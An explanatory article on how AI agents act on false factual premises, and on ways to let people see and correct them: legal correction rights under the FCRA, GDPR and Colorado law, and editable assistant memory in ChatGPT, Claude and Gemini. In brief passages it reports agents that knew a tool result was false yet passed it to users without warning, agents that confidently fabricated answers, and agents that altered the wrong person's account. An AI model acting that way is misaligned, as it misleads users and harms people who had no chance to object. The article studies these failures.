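# Showing people the factual premises an AI agent acts on, so that they can correct them

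## What an agent's factual premises are and how they go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to produce more text, also chooses and carries out actions, such as searching a database, cancelling a booking or deleting a folder. Some agents act for a person who gives them instructions. Organisations use similar systems to make decisions about people, such as who gets a flat. Both rely on factual premises, which are claims the model treats as true. If one of these claims is false, the action can go wrong even if everything else works. Often someone could have corrected the claim if they had seen it. Lawyers, designers and machine learning researchers have proposed several ways to show people these claims.

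A factual premise is a claim about the world, true or false, that an action or decision relies on. The economist Herbert Simon, in *Administrative Behavior* (1947), distinguished factual premises from value premises. Simonsen (1994) explains in *Herbert A. Simon* that value premises include goals and moral and legal constraints. In Simon's example of a park foreman, the factual premises concern budgets, work methods and unit costs, and the value premises concern standards of appearance and cleanliness. Simon counted a claim as factual "however conjectural", so even a wild guess at the cost of mowing is a factual premise.

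"Find a flat near the hospital" is a goal. "Refuse anyone with an eviction in the past five years" is a rule, and "it is fair to hold an old eviction against someone" is a value judgment. People can reject all of these, but not by producing a document that shows them to be false. Belief is different because its standard of correctness is truth. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the example of someone who believes he is head chef at a French restaurant but is not, and whose belief is defective for that reason alone.

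Factual premises are harder to separate from goals when the premise is about somebody's goal. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday and books a resort far from the meeting. The trip's purpose is the user's choice and is neither true nor false, but the agent's claim about that purpose was false, and the user could easily have corrected it.

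Whether a premise is settled, refuted or open when an agent acts depends on what the agent has observed. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms formally. Let S be the set of states the world might be in, and let σ be the subset of S that could have produced everything the agent has seen. A premise φ is the set of states in which it holds. The evidence settles φ if σ ⊆ φ, refutes it if σ ∩ φ = ∅, and otherwise leaves it open. For example, a user who asks an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that only one reservation fits. A search that shows one record but reports a total of two refutes that premise, while a search that returns only the first match, however many exist, leaves it open.

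### Where premises come from

Some premises come from training. A model holds its general knowledge in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can explicitly look up, update or delete an item there, so old knowledge is hard to replace. General knowledge also misleads an agent when the case is an exception. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 3,100 agent runs, describes a database agent that assumed every table had a column named "created_at", then kept inventing similar names. The agent presumably made this assumption because many databases do have such a column.

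Agents also take premises from the user's request, and the user's understanding of the situation may be wrong or out of date, as *BASIS* (2026) stresses. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned roughly 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries with five levels of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Models from 2025, using step-by-step reasoning, failed to challenge 26 to 42% of the false claims, and 37 to 70% when the query was a demand. Agents can make the same mistake even when they have tools to check. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) lists cases where the user describes a device loosely and the agent accepts the description without running the available diagnostic.

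However, putting a claim into words does not always make matters worse. Zhao and colleagues gave agents tasks such as deleting a folder whose record showed that it still held one item. Averaged over 16 such tasks, 27 agents went ahead in 67% of runs when the user said nothing about the contents, but in only 28% when the user wrongly called the folder empty. The agents seem to have treated the statement as something to check.

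An assistant's memory is the information it stores about a person and reuses in later conversations. It can go wrong when the system writes an entry or revises one. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user says they are now fascinated by parrots and are reconsidering their earlier dislike of them, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots". *MemGuard* (2026) distinguishes facts that were never stored, facts stored wrongly (such as a shellfish allergy recorded as a mild sensitivity) and facts that are out of date (such as a city the user has left). Revision can also damage a correct entry. In an example from *MemTrace* (2026), an artwork was made "last week", in August, but an update changed the date to October while the rest of the entry still looked correct.

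*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines where such errors begin. For 467 wrong answers from an assistant that remembers both text and images, the researchers replaced the output of each stage with a correct one to see which replacement restored the right answer. This located the source of 394 failures. Of these, 62% began before the assistant composed its answer: 34% when it retrieved memory entries, 18% when it wrote them and 10% when it updated them. Nothing in a faulty entry shows that it is wrong. In one case, the system had labelled a photograph of a wallflower as frangipani and later cited that label as evidence.

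Agents take some of their premises from tool results, and they accept these rather easily. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered the relevant part of correct tool results and counted how often the falsehood reached the final answer. When the falsehood was plausible, the average rate across 14 models was 68.0% for web search, 40.1% for summaries written by a second model and 35.5% for code output. This was only partly because the models didn't know the answers. On questions they had answered correctly without searching, the false search result still replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time. All 14 could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after a corrupted search. Larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted about half of the false search results. *When Tools Fail, Agents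 Fabricate* (2026) traces the mistake to the point where the agent first receives faulty data and accepts it without noticing a problem. In that study, 6 to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently making something up.

A tool can also mislead without returning anything false. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a search returned only the first of two matching records, with no sign that there was a second to ask about. The newest models tested, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, acted on that record in 93 to 100% of runs.

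The remaining premises are inferences, which the system derives for itself. One web agent in the collection by Wang and colleagues assumed that a page had loaded and began editing what it took to be Mark Johnson's profile, while the screen still showed someone else's. Another agent ran a command, missed the permission error, and planned its next steps as if the command had worked. *Agent-Diff* (2026) distinguishes four errors: forgetting an earlier step, inventing a state of affairs, guessing without checking, and asserting an invention as known truth. These errors need different remedies. A single lookup may correct a guess, while a forgotten step is already recorded in the agent's own log. An assistant may also save a bad inference to memory, where it will later look like something the user said.

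### Maria Lopez, an invented case

Maria Lopez, who is fictitious, applies for a flat. The letting agency's AI system searches court records for her name and finds an eviction case against another Maria Lopez, with a different date of birth, in a city where the applicant has never lived. The entry gives the date on which a landlord filed the case but not how the case ended. The system attaches it to her application and rejects her. She receives a message that her application was unsuccessful. The rejection relies on these factual premises:

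1. The eviction record is hers.
2. A court ordered the eviction.
3. A past eviction predicts missed rent.

Maria could refute the claim that the record is hers in a minute, if anyone showed it to her. The agency could also have refuted it by comparing dates of birth. Maria can't confirm or refute the claim that a court ordered the eviction, because she knows nothing about the case. The court, the landlord who filed it and the other Maria Lopez are the people to ask, and the system's evidence doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The link between eviction and missed rent is a generalisation about many tenants, so only someone with records of many tenancies could show it to be wrong. Maria's rent receipts would show that she pays on time, which is a good reason to let the flat to her, but they would not refute the generalisation.

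The agency also has a goal of renting to people who will pay, and a rule of refusing applicants who have been evicted. If Maria thinks the rule is harsh, her complaint is about fairness, and correcting the record would not resolve it.

Mistakes like this one happen to real tenants. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, advised companies that match renters to public records not to rely on a name alone, but to corroborate the match with something like a date of birth, a Social Security number or an address (The Markup, 2021). The CFPB's *Statement Regarding the Advisory Opinion to Curb False Identity Matching* says name-only matching is probably riskier for Hispanic people.

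### The user, the affected person and the hidden premise

The user of an agent is the person it acts for and takes instructions from. An affected person is anyone whose interests the agent's action affects, whether or not they use it. A decider is an organisation that uses an AI system to make or shape a decision about someone. The letting agency is both the user of its system and the decider. Maria is an affected person, and so is her namesake, whose court case is now in Maria's file.

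If Maria had sent her own assistant to look for flats, she would have been the user, and the assistant could have asked her about a doubtful premise in its next message. Bansal and colleagues describe this relation when they write that communication can help a user "correct misconceptions before irrevocable actions have been taken". Their account doesn't cover third parties, whom an agent may injure even while serving its user faithfully. Zhao and colleagues gave a simulated shop a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the second customer first, agents older than the newest models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The second customer wasn't part of those conversations, so had no chance to object.

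Maria is in the same position. She does not talk with the system, the message she receives omits the record, and the record may have passed through a screening company she has never heard of. According to the CFPB, US renters often pay for screening reports through their application fees but see little or none of them before the landlord decides. Some renters tried to correct a report, failed, and found the same bad information in the next one.

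Users are closer to the premise, but they can miss it too. Yang and colleagues found cases where an agent questioned a tool result in its reasoning trace (the working that some models write out before they answer) and even gave the correct value there, but then passed the false one to the user without warning. A premise that seems too obvious to mention, such as that there is only one Maria Lopez, may not be written down anywhere.

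### Three senses in which a model believes something

Someone has to establish what the premise was before showing it to Maria. For a language model, that depends on which of three candidates we count as its belief.

A model believes a claim in the first sense if it affirms the claim when asked. This self-report is easy to get, since the agency only has to type "Whose eviction record is this?" and read the reply.

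Belief can also mean what the model's activations encode, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from those numbers whether the model represents a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that such a representation counts as a belief to the degree that it is accurate where the model should know the answer, coherent when the sentence is negated or rephrased, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output.

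The third sense is what the model's actions depend on. One can test this by changing the claim and seeing whether the action changes, or by inferring from many choices the belief that best explains them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated probabilities of a diagnosis with their separate decisions about the same patients. The decisions contained information about the true diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out, though the gap was small for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) found that for highly capable models, a single inferred degree of belief predicts most answers and decisions about a case. Stated reasons match behavior less closely, at least in smaller models. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found that the attribute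 a model named as most important matched the one that best explained its choice in about 61% of cases.

Suppose the system rejects Maria's application and, when asked why, cites the eviction record. The agency then deletes the record and runs the application again. If the system now accepts her, the record mattered, but if it still rejects her, the decision rested at least partly on something else and correcting the record was not enough to change it.

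There are five competing views on how to make correction possible. The first is that affected people should have a legal right to see and correct the record. The second is that assistants should keep their memory in a form the user can read and edit. The third is that the agent should check its premises, ask about them or disclose them before it acts. Some researchers hold a fourth view, that it would be better to read the model's beliefs directly from its activations. The fifth is that whoever makes the decision should be responsible for getting the facts right, so that the people affected don't have to find the mistakes.

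## The case for a legal right to see and correct the record

Maria Lopez could have refuted the claim that the eviction record was hers, but nobody showed her the claim. Supporters of a legal right of correction want the law to require that people be shown such claims, because they believe no one should lose a job, a loan or a home over a false record they never saw.

The case for a law, rather than voluntary good practice, rests largely on incentives. A letting agency that accepts a bad tenant finds out within months, when the rent stops. If it wrongly rejects Maria, it lets the flat to the next applicant and never learns that she would have paid. So it has little reason to look for such mistakes and no easy way to notice them. Maria bears the loss, and she has the birth certificate that would settle the matter.

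A right to see and correct the record works whether a clerk, a scoring formula or a language model makes the decision, because it applies to the record. A person can see that a court file has the wrong date of birth without having to interpret a neural network.

Fairness also supports this right, even if errors are rare. If a screening system wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand, that person has still lost a home on evidence they had no chance to answer. American courts already apply this reasoning to governments. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before it stops their benefits. Private companies have no such constitutional duty, but Congress imposed a weaker statutory duty on some of them that same year.

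### From refusal to correction under US law

That statute was the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). Credit bureaus and private investigators were selling reports on people's debts, jobs and personal habits, usually without the subjects seeing them. Senator William Proxmire sponsored the bill to open these files to the people they described. Three years after it passed, an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare extended the idea to personal records in general. It said that no organisation should keep personal records whose existence is secret, and that everyone should have a way to correct a record about themselves.

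The FCRA applies to consumer reporting agencies, which are companies that assemble information about people and sell it for decisions on credit, insurance, jobs or housing. These agencies include the large credit bureaus and most tenant-screening companies. Suppose one of these screening companies sold the eviction record to Maria's letting agency.

The procedure starts with an adverse action notice. If the report contributed even partly to the refusal, the letting agency must tell Maria so and give her the screening company's name, address and telephone number. It must also tell her that she has 60 days to ask for a free copy of her file and that she may dispute its contents. It doesn't have to say which entry counted against her. Employers have a stricter duty, since they must give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. A job applicant can therefore object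 while the decision is still open, but by the time Maria hears about the report, the flat may already have gone.

When Maria asks for file disclosure, the screening company must show her all the information in her file at that time, except any risk scores. It must disclose its sources and list who obtained a report on her in the past year, or in the past two years for reports obtained for employment.

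Maria can then dispute the entry for free. The company has five business days to pass her dispute to whoever supplied the record and 30 days to reinvestigate, plus up to 15 more if she sends further relevant information during those 30 days. It must consider all the relevant information she submits. It may drop a dispute it reasonably judges frivolous, for instance because she gave too little information to investigate, but it must tell her why. The 1970 act required only reinvestigation "within a reasonable period of time", and Congress added the 30-day limit in 1996.

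If the entry proves inaccurate or incomplete, or if the company cannot verify it, the company must correct or delete it. Maria can show that the eviction case isn't hers, but she doesn't know whether a court ever ordered the eviction. Even so, the FCRA lets her dispute that claim too, and the company must then confirm it or remove it. The company must send her the result within five business days of finishing its investigation. It may restore a deleted entry only if the supplier certifies that the entry is complete and accurate, and it must then tell her.

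If the reinvestigation doesn't settle the dispute, Maria can add a statement giving her side. The company may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it. In later reports containing the entry, the company must mark it as disputed and include her statement or a fair summary, unless it has reasonable grounds to think the statement is frivolous. Adding a statement is the weakest remedy in the procedure, because a landlord with thirty applicants can choose one whose file has no dispute.

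People can sue over most violations, and a wilful one carries damages of $100 to $1,000 even without proof of financial loss. But most federal courts have read a 2003 amendment as ending private lawsuits over missing adverse action notices, which are the first step in the procedure. Without the notice, Maria wouldn't know that there was a report to ask for, or whom to ask.

The act also leaves a gap for AI agents, because it governs reports that one company assembles and sells to another. If the letting agency's own agent searched a court website and drew a conclusion, there would probably be no consumer report and so no duty to send a notice. It is less clear whether the act covers software vendors that build profiles of people. Job applicants who sued the hiring-software company Eightfold in 2026 want a court to treat it as a consumer reporting agency. The CFPB proposed applying the act's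 transparency and accuracy requirements to data brokers that sell financial records, but later abandoned the plan. Consumer Reports' *CFPB withdraws proposed rule* criticises that decision for leaving people without protection against inaccurate data.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez

In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealership. Staff told him in front of his family that he was on a list of suspected terrorists, Law & Crime reports. The dealership had bought a credit report on him from TransUnion, one of the three large US credit bureaus, and it carried an alert based on a list kept by the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). The list names terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American businesses may not deal. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, TransUnion at the time compared only first and last names.

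Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file and received two mailings, according to Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo Article III Standing in Class Actions* (2021). The first left out the alert. The second told him of the possible match, which was the false premise, but lacked the required summary of his rights, which explains how to dispute an error.

He sued for himself and for everyone to whom TransUnion had sent similar mailings over seven months, 8,185 people in all. They argued that TransUnion had failed to use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, had not disclosed their full files and had omitted the summary of rights. A jury awarded each of them about $984 in statutory damages and $6,353 in punitive damages, more than $60 million altogether. The appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million. According to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the two sides agreed that TransUnion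 had sent reports with the alert to other companies for only 1,853 class members, a number that turned out to be decisive. For the other 6,332, the alert had stayed in TransUnion's own files.

The Supreme Court ruled five to four for TransUnion in June 2021. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion, summarised in Pierce Atwood's *Supreme Court Addresses Concrete Harm, Limits Standing in FCRA Class Action*, held that a person must have suffered a concrete harm to sue for damages in a federal court, and that a breach of the statute does not amount to one by itself. The 1,853 could sue over the inaccurate alerts because they had suffered something close to defamation, but the 6,332 could not. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) notes that the Court also rejected the claims about the format of the mailings for everyone except Ramirez. The majority pointed out that there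 was no evidence that any other class member had even opened the envelopes.

The majority compared an alert that nobody had bought to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer. Justice Kagan, in dissent, asked why it was speculative that a company whose business is selling credit reports would sell one. Her question seems a good one, although the majority could answer that, for more than three quarters of the class, TransUnion sold no report during those seven months.

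The ruling didn't change the procedure, so anyone can still ask for their file and dispute it. But a right of correction does the most good before a landlord or car dealer buys the report, and the Court reduced what errors cost the bureau at that stage. The ruling also somewhat disadvantaged people who don't know about errors in their files, since someone who doesn't know about a false alert can hardly show that it has hurt them.

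### Access, rectification and contest in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, even if no one sells a report. If Maria lived in Vienna, she could write directly to the letting agency, whether the eviction record came from a screening company or from the agency's own agent.

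Under Article 15, she can ask whether the agency holds data about her and get a copy. The agency must also tell her why it uses the data, who has received it and, if it didn't come from her, any available information about the source. If the agency makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, it must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". It has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex.

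Article 16 gives her the right to rectification, which means she can have inaccurate personal data corrected "without undue delay" and incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. Article 18 lets her stop the agency from using a disputed item for most purposes while the agency checks it. The FCRA has no equivalent, so an American screening company can keep selling a disputed entry while it investigates.

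Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Because of the word "solely", an organisation can avoid the article by having an employee make a genuine decision. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in the 2023 SCHUFA case, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score.

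The regulation has no general equivalent of the American adverse action notice. EU consumer credit law requires a similar notice when a lender refuses a loan after checking a database, but a rejected tenant usually has to think to ask.

When people do ask, companies may give them useless answers. The Court of Justice addressed this in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit information company, had assessed her credit standing automatically and found it too weak. She asked how the company had reached that result, and it cited trade secrecy.

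The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand how the company reached it. It therefore held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet that standard. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company believed that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it had to give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which would weigh her interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy. National law could not rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret was involved.

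This goes further than disclosure of the file. An American screening company must show Maria everything it holds, but nobody has to tell her which entry lost her the flat. Under the Court's approach, the agency might have to tell her that the system would have accepted her without the eviction record, so she would know what to dispute. If the system is a language model, the agency would have to rerun the application without the record to check this, because a model's explanation of its decision can be wrong.

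In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to some of these rights in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would not change Article 16. It would reword Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision, while keeping the right to contest. It would also let organisations refuse or charge for an access request if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. That could matter to someone like Maria, who might want her file mainly to sue the agency. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could obtain his dental records without giving a reason, even though he wanted them for a possible claim against the dentist. The European Parliament and the Council must adopt the proposal before it can amend the GDPR, and this section describes the articles without the proposed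 changes.

### Colorado's new procedure

Colorado has gone further than most American states in creating a right of correction specifically for automated decisions. In May 2026 its governor signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces a broader 2024 AI law and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The legislature dropped requirements including impact assessments, risk-management programmes and a duty of reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). The new act relies much more on telling people what happened and letting them respond.

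The act covers decisions about housing, jobs, education, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies to a system if the system's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. An agency therefore can't avoid the act by having an employee approve the system's recommendations, as it might with Article 22.

Before using such a system, the agency must give notice of it, which it can do with a prominent public posting. If the decision goes against Maria, the agency has 30 days to send her a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. The agency must also explain her rights and give her a simple way to request the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of the personal data the system used. None of this has to include the eviction record itself. "Court records from a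 screening company" could satisfy the requirement, and Maria would still have to ask for the entry.

If she makes a further request, the agency must tell her how to obtain her personal data and how to correct anything "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate" that went into the decision. The act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. The agency must also offer a human review of the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

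The act relies on the state's existing privacy law for the correction procedure, which allows 45 days to answer a request and another 45 if necessary. With the 30 days allowed for the notice, Maria could wait four months, and the act doesn't require the agency to hold the flat. The privacy law also applies mainly to organisations that handle data on at least 100,000 Colorado residents a year, so it is unclear how much a small letting agency would have to do for her. Job applicants and employees fare somewhat better, because the privacy law usually excludes them but the act lifts that exclusion for this purpose.

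The act exempts technologies for preventing fraud and for complying with economic sanctions. TransUnion matched Ramirez to a sanctions list, so a Colorado resident with the same problem would probably have to rely on the FCRA.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so Maria couldn't sue under it. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. That looks like very little for a law that covers lending, hiring and housing across a state.

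The attorney general must also write rules for the act by 1 January 2027. The first draft, released on 11 August 2026, set detailed standards for what companies must disclose after an adverse decision and for what counts as meaningful human review (Byte Back, 2026). A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise Crenshaw objected was vague and not binding. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, asked for stronger rules. They also have reason to dislike the promise, since early enforcement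 would not focus on careless errors, such as an agency attaching the wrong Maria Lopez's court case to an application.

California's rules on automated decisions, which also bind businesses from January 2027, apply more narrowly, only when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business must give notice beforehand, let people opt out in some cases and explain on request how the system reached its result. The right to correct data comes from the state's general privacy law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) points out that Colorado's act reaches several kinds of data that California's rules exempt. Neither state lets people sue a business for ignoring a request.

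### Whether companies answer

None of these procedures helps if companies ignore the people who use them, and many do. In 2026 the advocacy team at Consumer Reports, an American non-profit, encouraged consumers to ask companies for their personal data and examined the responses to see how well new state privacy laws were working. A quarter of the companies and a third of the data brokers failed to fulfil the requests, according to its September report, *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data*.

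These volunteers had the support of an experienced organisation and were presumably more persistent than most people, so an ordinary applicant might do worse. They also tested only access, and a company that hands over a file may still refuse to correct it.

*Who's buying your personal data* (Lecher, 2026) describes one of the more than 100 files that had come back by mid-September, a 58-page file that the data broker Acxiom sent to Tracey Reed, a non-profit worker in Oregon. It covered her supposed income, education, jobs and spending, and named dozens of companies that had bought data or inferences about her. Reed said that much of it was wrong. She could say so only because a state law had entitled her to see the file, and her case illustrates what supporters of the right have in mind.

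An earlier, more systematic test had a worse result. Van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025) sent access requests by hand to all 543 data brokers then registered in California. More than 40% never replied, apparently in breach of the law. Those that replied asked for personal details to confirm who was writing, sometimes including details they hadn't held before. Some checking is necessary, since without it a stranger could get Maria's file, but it means people may have to give a broker more data to find out what it already has.

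Many people never use their rights over their data. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* (2026) reports that close to 150 of California's roughly 570 registered brokers had received no requests to delete data, according to their latest disclosures. Most people have never heard of these companies and have no particular reason to write to one.

Supporters can reply that an ignored request is a reason to enforce the right. This seems correct, but the argument is stronger under the FCRA and the GDPR, where a person can take the company to court, than in Colorado or California, where they must rely on a regulator to act. The tests also involved people who wrote to companies without knowing whether a file had ever harmed them. A tenant with an adverse action notice is better placed, because she knows which company supplied the report and has a good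 reason to follow up.

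## The case for assistant memory that the user can read and edit

A tenant who wants to correct a screening report has to find out which company holds it, write to that company and wait. AI assistants also keep notes about their users, but these could be much easier to correct. The notes are usually in ordinary sentences, so an assistant's maker could show them to users and let them change whatever is wrong. Supporters of readable memory think all the information an assistant holds about its user should be in a document that the user can read and edit.

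Suppose an assistant has saved "User is vegetarian" because the user once asked for a meat-free recipe for a guest. The assistant may rely on that note for months when it suggests restaurants, writes shopping lists and books travel. If the user can read the note, they can see at once that it is false, and deleting it should fix all later conversations. Without access to it, they would have to object to each bad suggestion and might never learn why they kept getting them.

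This argument relies on today's assistants passing memory to the model as text. The user can read the same sentence the model receives, without anyone having to interpret a neural network's activations to find the information it holds about the user. The argument is weaker if the developer shows users one text and gives the model another, because a user could then correct the first without changing the second.

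### Scrutable user models and open learner models

The idea is older than language models. In the 1990s, some programs kept a user model, a record of what a person knew, wanted or preferred, and adapted to it. Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, argued that user models should be scrutable, meaning that a person willing to make some effort could find out what the model contained and why.

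Kay's toolkit, called um, attached a list of evidence to each claim about the user. The list separated what the user had stated, what the program had observed, what it had inferred by a rule and what it had assumed from a stereotype. The program weighed this evidence only when it needed an answer. A user who disagreed with a claim could add a statement, and the program could rank that statement above its guesses. With Ronny Cook, Kay also built a viewer that showed users of a text editor the program's model of what they knew and let them ask for the justification.

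Susan Bull developed a similar idea for teaching software, where researchers call it an open learner model. Mr Collins, a program that Bull and Helen Pain presented in 1995, taught students where to put pronouns in European Portuguese. For each grammar rule, it displayed the student's confidence next to the program's estimate of the student's ability. A student who thought the estimate was wrong could challenge it, and could answer a test question to show that it was wrong.

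Mr Collins needed the test because students can be wrong about what they have learned. People are rarely wrong about whether they are vegetarian, so a plain edit is enough for many entries in an assistant's memory. But users can be wrong about other entries, just as students can be wrong about whether they know a grammar rule. For example, a user might delete a note about a drug allergy because they believe it is mistaken, even though their medical record confirms it.

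These systems showed that software could keep a model of a person that the person could examine, and that some people would look. Bull and Andrew Mabbott reported 20,000 inspections of one open learner model by university students. Those students looked because the model showed them what to revise, and an assistant's user seldom has such a reason. Getting people to use the controls was harder. Marek Czarkowski and Kay built web courses that let students see and change how the pages adapted to them, but they conceded in the title of their 2006 report that learners were "not quite ready for it yet".

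### How assistant memory works

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. The software around it creates the effect of memory in four steps.

The first is extraction, in which a model picks out what is worth keeping and writes it as short statements. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of ChatGPT that did this during a conversation, by sending the statement to a tool called "bio". *Reglos* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that waits for several messages to accumulate before a model extracts the facts, commitments and requests to forget.

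The next step is storage, in which the software compares each new statement with those it already holds. In Reglos, a model decides whether the statement is new, already known, a replacement for an older one or an extra detail.

When the user later asks a question, the software retrieves the entries that seem relevant. Reglos searches by meaning, by keyword and by links between people and things, then favours entries that are recent or match a time or place mentioned in the question.

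In the last step, insertion, the software adds the chosen entries to the prompt, the text the model receives, often with instructions on how to use them. If an assistant begins its answer to a question about dinner with "Since you're vegetarian", the prompt probably included a sentence saying so.

The memory page shows users only what the software has stored, so they can't see mistakes in the other steps. During development, Yang and colleagues traced 159 wrong answers from Reglos to their causes. In 48% of cases, the user had never stated the fact the question depended on, and in 16%, the user had stated it but extraction had missed it. In both groups, a person reading the page could have added the missing fact. In 4%, retrieval failed to find a stored fact. In the remaining 31%, the model had the right evidence in its prompt but still chose the wrong answer, so editing the memory would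 not have helped.

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users change

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can review much of this in a memory summary. They can type a correction into a text field, highlight a passage and correct it, or tell ChatGPT in conversation that something is wrong or out of date.

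OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or taken from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. A user could therefore find every line correct and still get a reply that relied on a false premise the summary left out.

A second control, the Sources button, may appear below an answer when ChatGPT has used personal information. It lists the past chat, saved memory, file or email that contributed. The user can open the source, correct or delete a saved memory, or mark the source as irrelevant. This helps users catch an error when they have just seen an odd suggestion and wonder where it came from. However, Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response", so an item that isn't listed may still have influenced the answer.

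When OpenAI introduced Sources with its GPT-5.5 Instant model, VentureBeat pointed out that companies often keep their own logs of what their software retrieved. If the log and the list of sources disagree, the company has to decide which to believe. Malcolm Harkins of the security firm HiddenLayer called Sources "directionally useful but insufficient on its own".

ChatGPT also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes it refer to the information less often but leaves the original source in place. This suits a user who is tired of hearing about a former partner, but it is a poor way to deal with a false claim, because a false premise is harder to notice when ChatGPT mentions it less often.

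Deleting a claim can take several steps, since the same detail may be stored in the memory summary, a saved memory, a regular or archived chat, a file and a connected app. Deleting a chat may leave behind a saved memory made from it, and deleting the saved memory doesn't delete the chat, so OpenAI tells users to remove both and then check the other places. People who delete one copy may reasonably think they have finished, and the page gives them no single button for removing a detail everywhere.

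Claude stores memory as a list of topics. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, this list shows everything Claude remembers, and the user can open any topic to edit or delete it. This is a stronger promise than OpenAI makes about its summary. As with ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not delete the memories made from it. Claude links to an earlier chat when it refers to one, but Anthropic describes no link from a stored topic to the message it came from. A user who finds a puzzling entry may have to search for its origin.

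By default, Claude doesn't save information on sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics. Users can allow Claude to save it, and a notice then appears each time it does. The notice helps with accuracy as well as privacy, because it appears while the user still remembers what they meant. Claude never saves some information, including criminal history and immigration status, even if the user asks.

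Google added a similar page to Gemini in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a summary that sorts personal details into categories such as relationships, work and interests. Users can edit it, remove details and look through a history of changes. Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the United States, though it also worked on Keverenge's free account abroad.

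In *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, Ellis (2026) describes deleting a personal detail from Gemini's memory. Ellis had told Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats, and the detail appeared in the summary in English. After Ellis typed an instruction to remove it, Gemini could no longer answer how many cats Ellis had, but it still remembered that Ellis had made a change concerning cats.

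Gemini's explanations of its replies are no more complete than ChatGPT's. Google promises only that Gemini "will try to" reference or explain the information it took from connected sources, and suggests that users ask if it doesn't. An older Google help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, warns that Gemini may display the label "Your saved info" by mistake. A user might then look for an error in an entry that had nothing to do with the reply.

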